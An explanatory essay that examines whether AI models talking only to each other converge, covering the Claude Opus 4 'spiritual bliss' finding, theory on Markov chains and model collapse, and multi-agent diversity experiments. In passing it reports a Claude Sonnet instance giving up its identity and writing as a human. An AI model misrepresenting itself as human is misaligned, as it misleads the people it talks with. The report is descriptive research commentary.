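# Does a lack of outside input make AI models' conversations with each other converge?

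## Closed-loop conversation and the missing-input explanation

A large language model is a program that takes text and generates a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer messages from a person. The messages can also come from another model, and for some years researchers and hobbyists have connected models to one another to see what they write when no one else takes part.

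Conversations between AI models tend to lose variety. Many drift toward a few themes or stock phrases, and some end with two models repeating the same line to each other dozens of times. One popular explanation is that the models get no outside input, since each reads only what they have already written. There are several competing explanations. Whether this one is correct has some practical importance, because developers now build systems in which models work together over many turns with little human supervision.

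A conversation is a *closed loop* if, after the opening, each model receives only text the models produced. A conversation between instances (running copies) of the same model is a *self-dialogue*, and most well-known closed loops are self-dialogues. *External input* means text from any other source that enters after the opening, such as a news story, a task, a search result or a message from a person.

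### How two instances talk to each other

*Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a simple program, about 300 lines of code, that connects two model instances. Each instance has its own history, a list of messages labeled "system" for standing instructions, "user" for what the other party wrote, and "assistant" for the instance's own replies. To produce each reply, the model reads the whole list from the top, and it has no other memory of the conversation. The program copies each instance's replies into the other's history under the "user" label, where a human's messages would normally go.

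Suppose that both instances, A and B, start with the system instruction "You are a helpful assistant", and that the seed (the opening message) is "Hello there". On the first turn, A reads the instruction and the seed and writes a greeting with an offer of help. The program records this reply as A's own message in A's history and as a user's message in B's. On the second turn, B reads the instruction and A's reply, but not the seed. Because of the label, a user appears to be offering to help B, which is unusual for a user. B writes a reply. On the third turn, A reads the instruction, the seed, its own first reply and B's reply, and writes again.

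From there the histories grow, and the human share of them shrinks. By turn 29, A is reading one human greeting and 28 messages from the two instances. Models normally pick each word by a weighted random draw, so two runs from the same seed message can go different ways, but that variation arises inside the loop and does not count as external input.

Connecting assistants to each other has side effects unrelated to a shortage of new text. Each instance treats another assistant as its user, and Zhang found that Claude models often began by disputing which of them was Claude. In one run, an instance of Claude Sonnet 4.0 gave in after two exchanges and wrote as a human for the rest of the conversation, asking for tips on working from home. The program also requires a reply at every turn, even when an instance has nothing to add, and in some of Zhang's runs Claude Opus 4.6 eventually produced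 invisible characters.

### The Claude Opus 4 finding

The subject became widely known through Anthropic's May 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's behaviour in tests before release. For a chapter on whether the model might have welfare of its own, researchers connected two instances of Opus 4 with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". They wanted to see what the model did without a human user, not to test whether isolation causes convergence.

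In 90 to 100% of these interactions, the two instances soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. The tone stayed warm throughout, and the instances went on to thank each other profusely and write spiritual or poetic text. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or nearly blank messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

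In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them and "love" in 95%. The most common emoji, a dizzy star, appeared in only 65.5% of transcripts, and the folded hands in 42.5%. The spiral emoji became something of a symbol of the finding because one transcript contained 2,725 of them. But the average was 15 per transcript, or about 3,000 in total, so that one conversation supplied roughly nine tenths of them.

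Later accounts often confuse the share of conversations that turned to philosophy with the share that ended in the spiritual state. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, for instance, reports that about 100% of open-ended conversations progress into the bliss state. The card reports 90 to 100% for the early turn toward philosophy, but only "most" for the spiritual ending.

When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation whenever they chose, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and gratitude, but they typically stopped without reaching the spiritual phase, the emoji or the silence. This later phase therefore needed a conversation that had to continue, although the early themes did not. Neither setup had outside input, so it is hard to attribute the whole pattern to isolation.

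*Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish in the magazine Asterisk, adds detail from inside the company. Bowman described bliss as the default outcome for Opus 4. He said prompts could steer the models elsewhere, but models left to talk about some topic would reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and then move on to bliss. Fish had expected the behaviour to need far more steering than it did. Both were unsure of the cause.

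Neither the card nor the interview reports running the same conversations with outside text coming in. The finding is also specific to its model. Other Claude models tend toward other themes, with "performativity" the most common topic for Opus 4.6, according to the notes in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*. Opus 4 itself reached the bliss state in about 13% of evaluations that gave it a task or role.

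### Narrowing, shared endpoints and repetition loops

People use "convergence" for at least three different results, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

*Narrowing* is a fall over time in the range of meanings or topics within one conversation. The LessWrong post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reproduces a long exchange between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from another developer. The exchange begins with how language models form replies, moves through emergence and memory, and then stays on the mystery of the models' own nature, even as they add new metaphors, including violins, weather systems, melting snowflakes and "wonder that wonders about wondering". Researchers usually measure narrowing with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A conversation narrows when its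 later messages lie closer together than its earlier ones.

Separate conversations have a *shared endpoint* when they reach the same theme or style despite different openings. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had instances of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. The embeddings of each model's final messages were closer to one another than to those of the nearest other model. The calculation first subtracts the average embedding for each topic, so the similarity is mostly in the manner of arguing, and the debates did not all end on one subject. The Opus 4 conversations also shared an endpoint, but they are a weaker test because their openings were all some form of "do as you like".

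In a *repetition loop*, the same or nearly the same text recurs turn after turn. Zhang saw two instances of Sonnet 4.0 repeat one exchange for dozens of turns, in which the first wrote that it had no new questions and the second replied that it would leave it there. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026) recorded a run in which a version of the open model OLMo alternated between two blocks of an AI risk-assessment framework, word for word.

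Conversations can each become repetitive without converging on the same endpoint. In one experiment in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), models with extra training for diversity fell into repetitive and often nonsensical sequences in every run, but the sequences differed between runs. A measure of distance between runs rose, so the training would have looked successful on that measure alone.

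"Attractor" is a stronger word than any of these because it implies that a conversation enters a pattern from many openings and returns to it after a disturbance. The Opus 4 card documents conversations entering such a pattern, but its open-ended experiments did not disturb them to test whether they returned to it.

### Three strengths of the explanation

The suspicion that a machine needs outside input is much older than chatbots. Kong and colleagues trace it to Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate nothing, and to Alan Turing's reply a century later. Turing granted that a person might inject an idea into a machine and get a single response before it fell quiet, like a struck piano string. He asked whether some machine could instead turn one idea into a growing chain of further ideas. A closed loop of language models is a fairly direct way to test this,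 since the models start from a single seed and the transcript shows how long they keep producing new ideas from it.

The modern version of the suspicion can mean three things.

The missing-input explanation can mean that isolation is *sufficient* for convergence, so that any closed loop will converge if it runs long enough, whatever the model or seed. Kong and colleagues come closest to this claim in print. They ran groups of three instances with no topic and no exchange with the environment, and concluded that semantic contraction can arise "through recursive self-conditioning alone", that is, from models reading their own output, with no retraining. Elsewhere they hedge, calling the proposed mechanism a candidate. The LessWrong post on Sonnet 4.5 makes a looser version of the claim, that two models with no particular instructions and "nothing to introduce variety" will usually fall into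 a repetitive loop. This allows for exceptions, and it combines two conditions, a lack of instructions and a lack of variety, that an experiment would have to test separately.

It can also mean that isolation is *necessary*, so that convergence happens only when nothing comes in. If so, a steady supply of outside text prevents convergence. Kong and colleagues lean toward this remedy when they stress the importance of continuously renewing such systems with new data and perspectives, but that advice does not follow if isolation is only known to be sufficient. Even if a closed loop always converges, an open one might also converge for some other reason.

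The most modest reading is that some other tendency causes the convergence, and isolation only removes whatever normally holds it in check. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Alexander, 2025) takes this view. On this account, Claude has a slight lean toward spiritual talk, too small to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, and "absent any grounding" it accumulates over many exchanges until it takes over. The essay compares this to an image generator that redraws its own picture hundreds of times and turns a slight bias into a caricature. Ko and Geiping summarise a related argument, that without a human partner a model's character settles into whichever mode training reinforced most. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* includes a third variant among several conjectures, that models may have preferences they ordinarily satisfy by helping users, and with no user present they look for satisfaction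 elsewhere.

Each version commits its holder to something different once outside text enters the conversation.

| Isolation is... | If outside text keeps arriving | If it appears briefly and is then removed | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient | No prediction without a further assumption | Convergence delayed at most, since the loop has closed again | A closed loop that runs very long without converging |
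| necessary | Convergence prevented | Prevented while the text is in view; may follow later | Convergence while outside text keeps arriving |
| permissive | Redirected or delayed if the text pulls against the tendency; unaffected if it does not | A return to the same endpoint | Equal convergence in a model without the suspected tendency |

The permissive version is the easiest to reconcile with any result, but it is definite only if its defender names the tendency in advance. Even then, it may not fit the details. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers of Bowman and Fish, pointed out that a self-reinforcing tendency should make the conversations more and more manic, but they wind down into near silence. Fish agreed that the changes of phase were puzzling. The conjecture in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* that positions converge "leaving less to say" fits the silence better, and it is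 closer to the idea of a conversation running out of material.

Readers of such transcripts have also compared the models to two people in sensory deprivation tanks who can do nothing but take turns talking to each other by radio, indefinitely. Some doubt that the people would do any better, and cite the mental breakdown that isolation can cause in prisoners. Others note that people get hungry, cold and sleepy, and that each of these bodily changes gives them something new to talk about.

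The comparison makes the necessary version vivid, but I think it misdescribes the model's situation... 

A person in a sensory deprivation tank loses a stream of sensation that normally never stops. A chat model has no such stream, because text is all it receives in these conversations, with or without a human. In a closed loop it receives as much text as before, but the text comes from a model instead of a person. Two people in adjoining cells, with their bodies and memories but no news, would be a closer match, though even they would not form a strictly closed loop, since hunger and cold come from outside the conversation.

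There are five main alternatives to the missing-input explanation. Agreeable models may amplify whatever their partner offers. Character training may have given them a leaning toward certain themes, or the text they learned from may supply those themes. Small biases may compound when each reply builds on the last. Models with no way to stop may fill the remaining turns with whatever is left. All of these can happen in a closed loop, so transcripts of isolated models aren't enough to distinguish them from a shortage of new material. Adding input doesn't necessarily distinguish them either, because a message from a person brings new text but may also bring a change of topic, a partner who disagrees, or permission to stop, any of which could break the pattern.

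## What theory predicts when nothing new enters

Mathematicians describe a step-by-step process by its state and a rule that turns each state into the next. If x(t) is the state at step t, a system that depends only on itself follows x(t+1) = F(x(t)). A system that also receives outside input u(t) follows x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)). For a conversation between models, x is roughly the transcript so far, and F is the process by which the models write the next turn. In a closed loop, u is empty after the opening.

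If isolation is sufficient for convergence, a conversation with an empty u must settle for every F. Several theorems seem to support this claim, but each needs further assumptions, mostly about F.

### A single input and a steady one

Suppose x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t), so at each step the system keeps 80% of its state x and adds the input u. With no input, the state shrinks toward 0 from any starting value. A single input of 1 raises the state from 0 to 1, but only 0.11 remains after 10 more steps and about 0.001 after 30. A constant input of only 0.1 holds the state at 0.5 for as long as it continues, because at 0.5 the system loses 0.1 per step.

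The schedule of inputs matters as well as the total amount. One input of 3 every 30 steps supplies the same total as 0.1 at every step and gives the same average state, but the state is below 0.1 for 14 of every 30 steps. An experimenter would find almost no effect just before each input and a large one just after. Kong and colleagues used a similar schedule when they inserted unrelated text every 30 rounds. Making the input larger helps little, because an input ten times as large takes only about ten more steps to fade to the same level. Kong and colleagues derive a similar rule for openings, in which a more varied start delays convergence only slightly.

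All this depends on the assumption that each step multiplies the system's state by 0.8. If the multiplier were 1, a single input would never fade. If it were 1.1, an input of 1 would grow to about 17 after 30 steps. Turing had something like this in mind when he compared an inventive machine to a nuclear pile above its critical size, where one neutron sets off a growing chain reaction. Kong and colleagues describe their own systems as subcritical, meaning that disturbances die out. But the systems with multipliers of 0.8, 1 and 1.1 are equally closed, so closure can't determine whether an input fades, persists or grows.

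The example also has only one resting point. If we add a second at 2, the state moves a fifth of the way toward 0 at each step when it is below 1, and a fifth of the way toward 2 when it is above 1. An input of 0.9 fades as before. An input of 1.1 moves the state past 1, and with no further input the state reaches 1.9 after 10 steps. Two inputs of 0.6 on consecutive steps also move it past 1, but the same inputs 10 steps apart do not.

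A conversation with more than one attractor could behave in the same way. A single outside message might move two models from exchanging farewells to discussing consciousness, where they would stay. The message would have changed the subject permanently, but the conversation would be as repetitive as before. A lasting change of subject is therefore weak evidence that outside text prevents convergence.

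### Losing track of the opening

Kong and colleagues present several results from information theory alongside their experiments, calling them "motivating analogies". They say these analogies do not show that collapse is unavoidable, but they are still the most developed theoretical case for the missing-input explanation.

The first is the *data processing inequality*. It concerns *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which is how much information, in bits, X contains about Y. In a *Markov chain* S₀ → S₁ → S₂ → …, each state depends only on the one before it, so I(S₀; Sₜ) ≤ I(S₀; Sₜ₋₁). Later states never contain more information about the start than earlier ones did, and they usually contain less.

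If people in a line pass on the result of a coin toss, and each reports the opposite of what they heard 10% of the time, the first person's report carries 0.53 bits about the toss, the second person's 0.32, and the tenth person's less than 0.01. But the tenth person is still as likely to report heads as tails, so their reports are as varied as the first person's. Similarly, a random-number generator can lose all trace of its start while its output remains as varied as possible. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the general point that a chain can create information, but not information about what came earlier.

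A conversation can also narrow without losing information about its opening. If two models only repeated the seed to each other, they would be in a repetition loop from the first turn, but every message would reveal the opening perfectly. So neither forgetting the start nor narrowing implies the other.

The inequality also applies poorly to a transcript. Each instance rereads its whole history at every turn, so if the state is the transcript, it keeps all the information about the opening. That information can start to disappear once the conversation outgrows the *context window*, the most text a model can read at once, or if the program shows the model only part of the history. Kong and colleagues' agents read a buffer of recent messages and a selection of older ones, but they also see their standing instructions at every turn.

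The inequality does limit what models can learn about the outside world by talking to each other. Two models cannot work out this morning's news by discussing it. Discussion can still help somewhat, because, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out, further computation can make better use of information that the inputs already contain.

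*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the inequality to copies of a model debating whether some evidence supports a claim. In one debate format, accuracy stayed at 88% of its level without debate, while a score for how well the evidence supported the individual statements in the reasoning fell by 43%. A format that went back to the evidence in every round kept 98% of the score. This is a good reason to return to the sources, but the evidence was the same each time, so the benefit did not come from new input. The score also measures only how well statements are supported, which can fall even as a debate covers a wider range of ideas.

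Shin connects the result to DeGroot's 1974 model of consensus, in which people repeatedly move their opinions toward one another's. If two people start at 0 and 10, and each moves a tenth of the way toward the other in every round, the gap between them shrinks by a fifth per round and both approach 5. The model does predict narrowing in a closed group, but this comes from the averaging. If each person moved away from the other, the gap would grow. The corresponding assumption for language models is that they are agreeable, which is one of the rival explanations for convergence.

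### Settling into a stationary distribution

Many Markov chains have a *stationary distribution*, the long-run probabilities of each state, which do not depend on where the chain began. For the line of people, it is an even chance of heads or tails. Each person multiplies the distance from even by 0.8. The difference between this factor and 1 is the *spectral gap*, here 0.2, and a larger gap means the chain settles faster. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) gives the general form, in which the distance from the stationary distribution after t steps is at most a constant times ρᵗ, for some ρ below 1.

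Kong and colleagues use this to suggest how variety might fall over time:

H(Pₜ) ≈ H(P\*) + [H(P₀) − H(P\*)] e^(−γt)

H is *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is and equals 0 when the outcome is certain. P₀ is the starting distribution, P\* is the stationary one, and γ is how fast the system settles. If H(P\*) is 4 bits and γ is 0.1, a system that starts at 10 bits falls to about 6.2 after 10 steps, while one that starts at 0 bits rises to about 2.5. Conversations with the same seed all begin in the same state, so the entropy across them starts at 0 and can only rise at first. Under the formula, entropy moves toward H(P\*) from above or below, and H(P\*) need not be low.

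A language model's conversation may well stay varied in the long run. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat the entire contents of the context window, rather than the transcript, as the state. They prove that such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution, and they expect a good model's to be "heavy-tailed", with rare texts still turning up. A conversation that had reached this distribution would range over everything the model can write. Conversations with different seeds would converge only in that each would eventually produce the same texts with the same frequencies.

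The speed of settling also fits the analogy poorly. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a string of 0s and 1s and varied its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random each choice is. The model reached its stationary distribution in 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and in 300 steps at 1. At 0.2, the model had still not reached that distribution after a million steps, because a chain with so little randomness stays near its starting point. Two models that exchange the same line for dozens of turns look more like the low-temperature case. They seem to have become stuck before reaching the stationary distribution, whereas a chain that settled quickly would have moved on.

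The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a real conversation gets close to its long-run behaviour. The bound on settling time depends on the smallest probability of moving from one full window to any other within one window's length of text. GPT-3 has more than 10^9,600 possible windows, so this probability cannot exceed one in 10^9,600, and the guaranteed settling time is far longer than any real conversation. Actual settling may be much faster, but the theorem is no reason to expect it within 30 turns or 1,000 rounds.

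Kong and colleagues add that a system's sensitivity to interventions may decay geometrically as it settles. That is plausible for a change to the opening. But a lasting change, such as a different standing instruction or a steady supply of news, alters the rule that produces each new state, so it can move the resting point, as the constant input of 0.1 moved it from 0 to 0.5.

### Feeding on its own text can widen or narrow the output

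The models' random draws keep adding variation to a closed loop, but measurements are needed to tell whether this is enough to offset narrowing. Two groups have measured what happens within a single long generated text, with opposite results.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave models the first 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of an article, story or program and had them continue for up to 1,024 more. Most were *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The entropy of the next-token choice rose as the models' own output made up more of the text, whereas human text stays about equally predictable throughout. They attribute this to the model occasionally picking a rare token, which leaves it continuing unfamiliar text and leads to stranger choices. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language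 Models* (2019) had already found the same rise in GPT-2. So without new input, models' output can become incoherent instead of repetitive.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that the number of plausible next tokens usually falls as the text gets longer. This happened in both base models and assistants, although the assistants had two to five times fewer options overall and up to ten times fewer at the beginning of the text. When the researchers replaced the beginning with random tokens, the number of options jumped, then declined again as the model continued. This resembles the single fading input in the worked example, except that the random tokens stayed in the context while their effect wore off. Keeping an input in the context may therefore not be enough to preserve its effect.

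Both groups tested base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, so the type of model probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. A likelier reason is that Yang and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens, which together made up the last 10% of the probability. Cao and colleagues blame these tokens for derailing the text. They also found that lowering the temperature or training the model to follow instructions reduced entropy, and that in the largest instruction-trained models it ended up too low. If that explanation is right, the direction of change without outside input depends on the training and the sampling settings. However, next-token variety differs from variety of topic, since a model can move through many subjects in very predictable sentences.

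### How much the weights hold

Kong and colleagues' last analogy uses *Kolmogorov complexity* (K), the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text. A program can reproduce the output of round t if it contains the model M, the opening x₀ and the number of rounds to run. This gives K(xₜ) ≤ K(M) + K(x₀) + log t + c, where c is a constant. Since log t grows very slowly, they describe the system as "trapped within its own complexity class".

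That limit leaves a lot of room, because K(M) is very large. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers, or weights, in a model). At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 29 billion bits. If three agents each write 200 tokens a round for 1,000 rounds, they produce 600,000 tokens, or about 2.4 million characters, which take up 19 million bits as uncompressed text. The weights would hold roughly 1,500 times as much as the conversation. This figure is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. But even at 2 bits per parameter, the low end of the range in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), the weights would hold more than 800 times as much as the conversation.

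The random draws loosen the bound further, because a program that reproduced the conversation would need a record of every draw. Low complexity also doesn't imply little variety. A short program can print the digits of pi with no input after it starts, and the digits never fall into a repeating cycle.

Models in a closed loop therefore leave nearly all of their material unused rather than running out of it. The question is why they keep returning to the same small part.

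### The comparison with model collapse

The effect of outside input is much better documented in training than in conversations between models. *Model collapse* usually means that models trained on the output of earlier models get worse and less varied with each generation, although *Position* (2025) counted eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict.

A bag of 100 balls, each a different colour, shows how variety can disappear. In each round, a ball is drawn, its colour noted, and the ball put back, 100 times. A new bag is then filled with one matching ball for each draw. About 63 colours survive the first round and about 47 the second. A lost colour can never return, so eventually only one remains. Rare kinds of text disappear from recursively trained models in a similar way, because each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous one's output.

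Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops. In the first, each model learned only from the previous model's output. The second mixed that output with a fixed set of real data, and the third added new real data at every generation. Only the third avoided degradation, according to the summary in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024). *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) adds that a verifier, which checks the synthetic data before training, can also prevent degradation. At the time, no closed training loop without outside knowledge had prevented it completely. Among established results, these probably come closest to the missing-input explanation.

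In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories, had the models write a new collection, trained fresh models on that collection, and repeated the process. The error on held-out stories rose when each new collection replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and added each new collection to the training data. The larger amount of data only partly explains this, because models trained on purely synthetic collections of the same size still got worse, though more slowly.

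They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the added errors shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error. Keeping the old data prevented collapse here, since no outside data arrived after the start. Even the original stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

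Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagree with Alemohammad and colleagues partly about what counts as success. They ask only that the error stay bounded, while *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* uses "preventing" only for loops whose later models are at least as good as the first. Later work has tended to find stricter requirements for avoiding collapse. Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, proves that collapse occurs in simplified settings unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data stay in use. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that prevention takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that small fixed proportions are not enough.

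Kong and colleagues argue that something similar happens in conversation. Models can learn patterns from the text in front of them, so each message slightly changes what the next model is likely to write, and common phrases may replace rare ones. Ott uses the term "context collapse" for a similar problem, in which the context deteriorates during one long generation. Kong and colleagues also suggest that text from closed loops may already have lost variety before anyone trains on it, in which case training would compound the loss.

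But the comparison with model collapse doesn't show how much fresh human data a conversation would need. A conversation normally keeps its old messages, so it is more like training in which new data are added to the original data than training in which they replace it. But the original data in that training were a large collection of stories, while a conversation may start with a two-word greeting. Fresh human data also show a model in training the full range of human writing. One news story can't do that in a chat, and the chat isn't supposed to match any human range, so we can't use results about training to work out how much outside input a conversation needs. A collapsed model has also lost rare material from its weights, and only further training can restore it. Two instances that have spent 100 turns on cosmic unity still have the same weights, so they can draw on everything they had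 before when they start a new conversation.

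## Measured conversations that receive nothing after the opening

Theory doesn't settle whether a closed loop of language models will converge, so answering the question requires running one and measuring the text. Kong and colleagues did this with groups of models that talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no particular topic.

### Three agents in an "infinite space"

The standard experiment uses three instances of one model. Each instance, or agent, receives a name, the names of the other two, and the instruction "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." The prompt also invites any action, alone or with the others, but sets no topic, goal or role.

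In each round, the agents act in random order and write up to 200 tokens each. A separate model, the referee, classifies every message. If a message addresses the other agents, the program forwards it to them, and each writes a reaction that goes back to the speaker. The agents never see the referee's classifications, so they receive no outside input.

Before writing, an agent reads its instruction, the messages from the last few rounds, and older messages that the program retrieves from a database because they seem relevant. The database holds only past exchanges between the agents. Kong and colleagues ran this setup three times with each of five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini), for a total of 15 runs of 1,000 rounds each. The agents cannot leave, so they are both isolated and obliged to keep writing, as in most of the Opus 4 conversations.

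### Distance, topics and vocabulary

The researchers cut each run into 100 intervals of 10 rounds and turned the text of each interval w into an embedding, e(w). They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. This gives three measures of distance:

- *Within-run diversity* is the distance from the opening, 1 − cos(e(w), e(1)).
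- *Divergence degree* is the distance from the previous interval, 1 − cos(e(w), e(w−1)).
- *Cross-run diversity* is the distance between two runs i and j at the same point, 1 − cos(eᵢ(w), eⱼ(w)), averaged over all pairs of runs.

As a check that such distances reflect differences in meaning, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of 200 pairs of intervals without seeing the distances. The ratings fell as distance rose, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

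The text of the last 500 rounds was an average distance of 0.192 from the text of the first 10. In the second half of the runs, the distance from the first 10 rounds grew by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from no growth.

Kong and colleagues describe this as contraction, but their measure compares each interval with the first, so it starts at zero and can only rise from there. The conversations moved a short way from the opening and then stayed at about that distance. Late intervals could still differ much more from each other than from the opening. A cosine distance of 0.192 is an angle of about 36 degrees, so two late intervals on opposite sides of the opening could be about 72 degrees apart, a distance of 0.69.

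The better evidence for narrowing comes from measures that don't refer to the opening. For one of them, the researchers used a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, and had it find 20 such groups, or topics, across all the transcripts. If pₖ is the share of topic k in an interval, the *effective number of topics* is

N = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Text split evenly between two topics scores 2 for topical breadth, and text split 80 to 20 scores 1.65. The average score fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100. The researchers repeated the analysis with 60 combinations of topic count (between 10 and 50) and random starting point, and the score fell every time.

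The other measure is the *normalized Vendi score*. The researchers drew ten fragments of 16 tokens from one part of a run, embedded them, and put the cosine similarities between them in a 10-by-10 table. With each entry divided by 10, the eigenvalues λᵢ of the table (numbers that summarise how much the fragments overlap) add up to 1, and the score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ) / 10

Ten identical fragments score 0.1 and ten completely unrelated ones score 1. The score fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run's messages to 0.696 in the last third, which means the variety in ten fragments fell from that of about 7.2 unrelated ones to that of about 7.0.

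| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics | 2.38 | 1.65 |
| Probability of the leading topic | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Change in topics between neighbouring intervals | 0.165 | 0.103 |
| Normalized Vendi score | 0.716 | 0.696 |
| New words per 100 words | 4.74 | 0.70 |

The models meanwhile kept introducing new words. New words become rarer in any long text because the common ones have already appeared, but in the last 200 rounds the models introduced them at twice the rate that random draws from the run's overall word frequencies would produce.

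The conversations narrowed. The mix of topics within each interval shrank by almost a third, and the models also changed topic less from one interval to the next, so they weren't just taking up one topic at a time. Short fragments stayed nearly as varied as before, but they were only 16 tokens long, or about a dozen words, so their Vendi score may depend more on phrasing than on subject. Even so, "semantic collapse" is a strong term for changes of this size.

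### Staying near the opening and reaching a shared endpoint

All runs of a given model begin with the same instruction and differ only in the agents' names and the random draws. If each run stays near its opening, the runs also stay near one another, even if nothing draws them together. A small distance between runs is therefore weak evidence of a shared endpoint, and testing for one requires runs with different openings. Kong and colleagues also found that different models ended in partly different regions.

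The content of the Phi-4 runs also seems to have stayed the same more than it shifted. Grouping Phi-4's intervals by similarity produced two clusters, one about clarifying tasks and structuring responses and the other about feedback, learning and implementation, and both appeared in all three runs. Across the five models, runs often stayed in one cluster for long stretches and followed no common sequence from early clusters to late ones. Phi-4's agents talked like assistants waiting for work even though they could do anything they liked in an infinite space, which suggests a habit from training more than a gradual loss of ideas.

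The Opus 4 conversations, by contrast, moved from an open invitation to Sanskrit and near silence. Measured by distance from the opening, such a conversation would probably look diverse even as its messages lost their content. Kong and colleagues found this problem with the diversity training that produced repeated nonsense. The training raised the distance from the opening by 0.40, but when they measured from the second interval instead, the increase was only 0.09 and no longer statistically reliable. A conversation stuck in a repetition loop can therefore be farther from its opening than a fairly wide-ranging one.

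### The comparison with people on Reddit

To compare models with people, Kong and colleagues took six questions from AskReddit, a forum where people post open questions, and gave each one to groups of three agents from four models. They kept 20,000 tokens of replies from each human thread and each group of agents, and measured how far each later 200-token window was from the first. The average distance was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models, and people scored higher on all six questions. The Vendi score, calculated here on longer fragments, was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models.

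People on Reddit bring in their own lives and the day's news, which may contribute to the gap, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. A popular thread has many contributors and new ones keep arriving, while each model group has the same three members throughout. Many commenters answer the question without reading the other answers. Sorting comments by time also mixes separate branches of the discussion, so neighbouring comments may be unrelated.

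The researchers adjusted for the number of contributors, and the gap in distance shrank only from 0.140 to 0.126. However, no model group had more than three members, so the adjustment depends on the assumption that extra contributors would affect models and people in the same way. The researchers present it as a check on the result, not as a matched comparison.

The timing of the gap is more informative, because models that were running short of material should start out about as varied as people and fall behind later. In a larger comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, the gap was already there at the second message, whose distance from the first was 0.690 for people and 0.283 for models. The gap had narrowed by the 92nd message, when the distances were 0.748 and 0.458. This comparison is rougher, because the models had no topic and differences in message length account for about a quarter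 to a third of the average gap.

The matched threads show a similar pattern. From the first three tenths of the text to the last three, the models' Vendi score fell by 0.015 and the people's rose by 0.025. The gap between them therefore widened by 0.040, about an eighth of the overall gap of 0.313. Isolation may explain this widening, but most of the gap was there before the models had been isolated for long. The study mainly compares people with models. To test the effect of outside input, an experimenter would have to run the same models with and without it, or have three people discuss the same question without it.

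### Is rereading the cause?

Kong and colleagues suggest that conversations narrow because models keep rereading their own text. Several of their experiments are relevant to this idea, but most have only three runs per model and could miss a moderate effect.

In one experiment, an agent wrote alone for 200 rounds, with its memory intact, after the other two agents in its group were removed. Its text moved away from the opening and levelled off, much as the groups' text had. None of the four models ended reliably nearer to or further from its opening when alone than in a group of three. The pattern therefore doesn't require a partner, which counts against the idea that agreeable models amplify each other.

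They also tried to make the models less agreeable. In Llama 3 8B, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates answers that match a user's opinions from answers that don't, and steered the model away from matching. Its preference for matching answers fell by 58%, but its group conversations were no more diverse. When asked whether it agreed that 2+2=4, the steered model began its answer with "No" and then called the equation a fact, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a model that is only less agreeable.

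Both results are compatible with the rereading explanation, but neither tests it, since a lone agent and a steered one still reread their own text. A more direct test is to give the models less of that text to reread. With GPT-4-mini, the researchers switched off the database of older messages and left only the recent ones. Diversity, measured as the distance between runs, fell by 0.178, but it should have risen if rereading narrows a conversation. The text also stayed closer to its opening.

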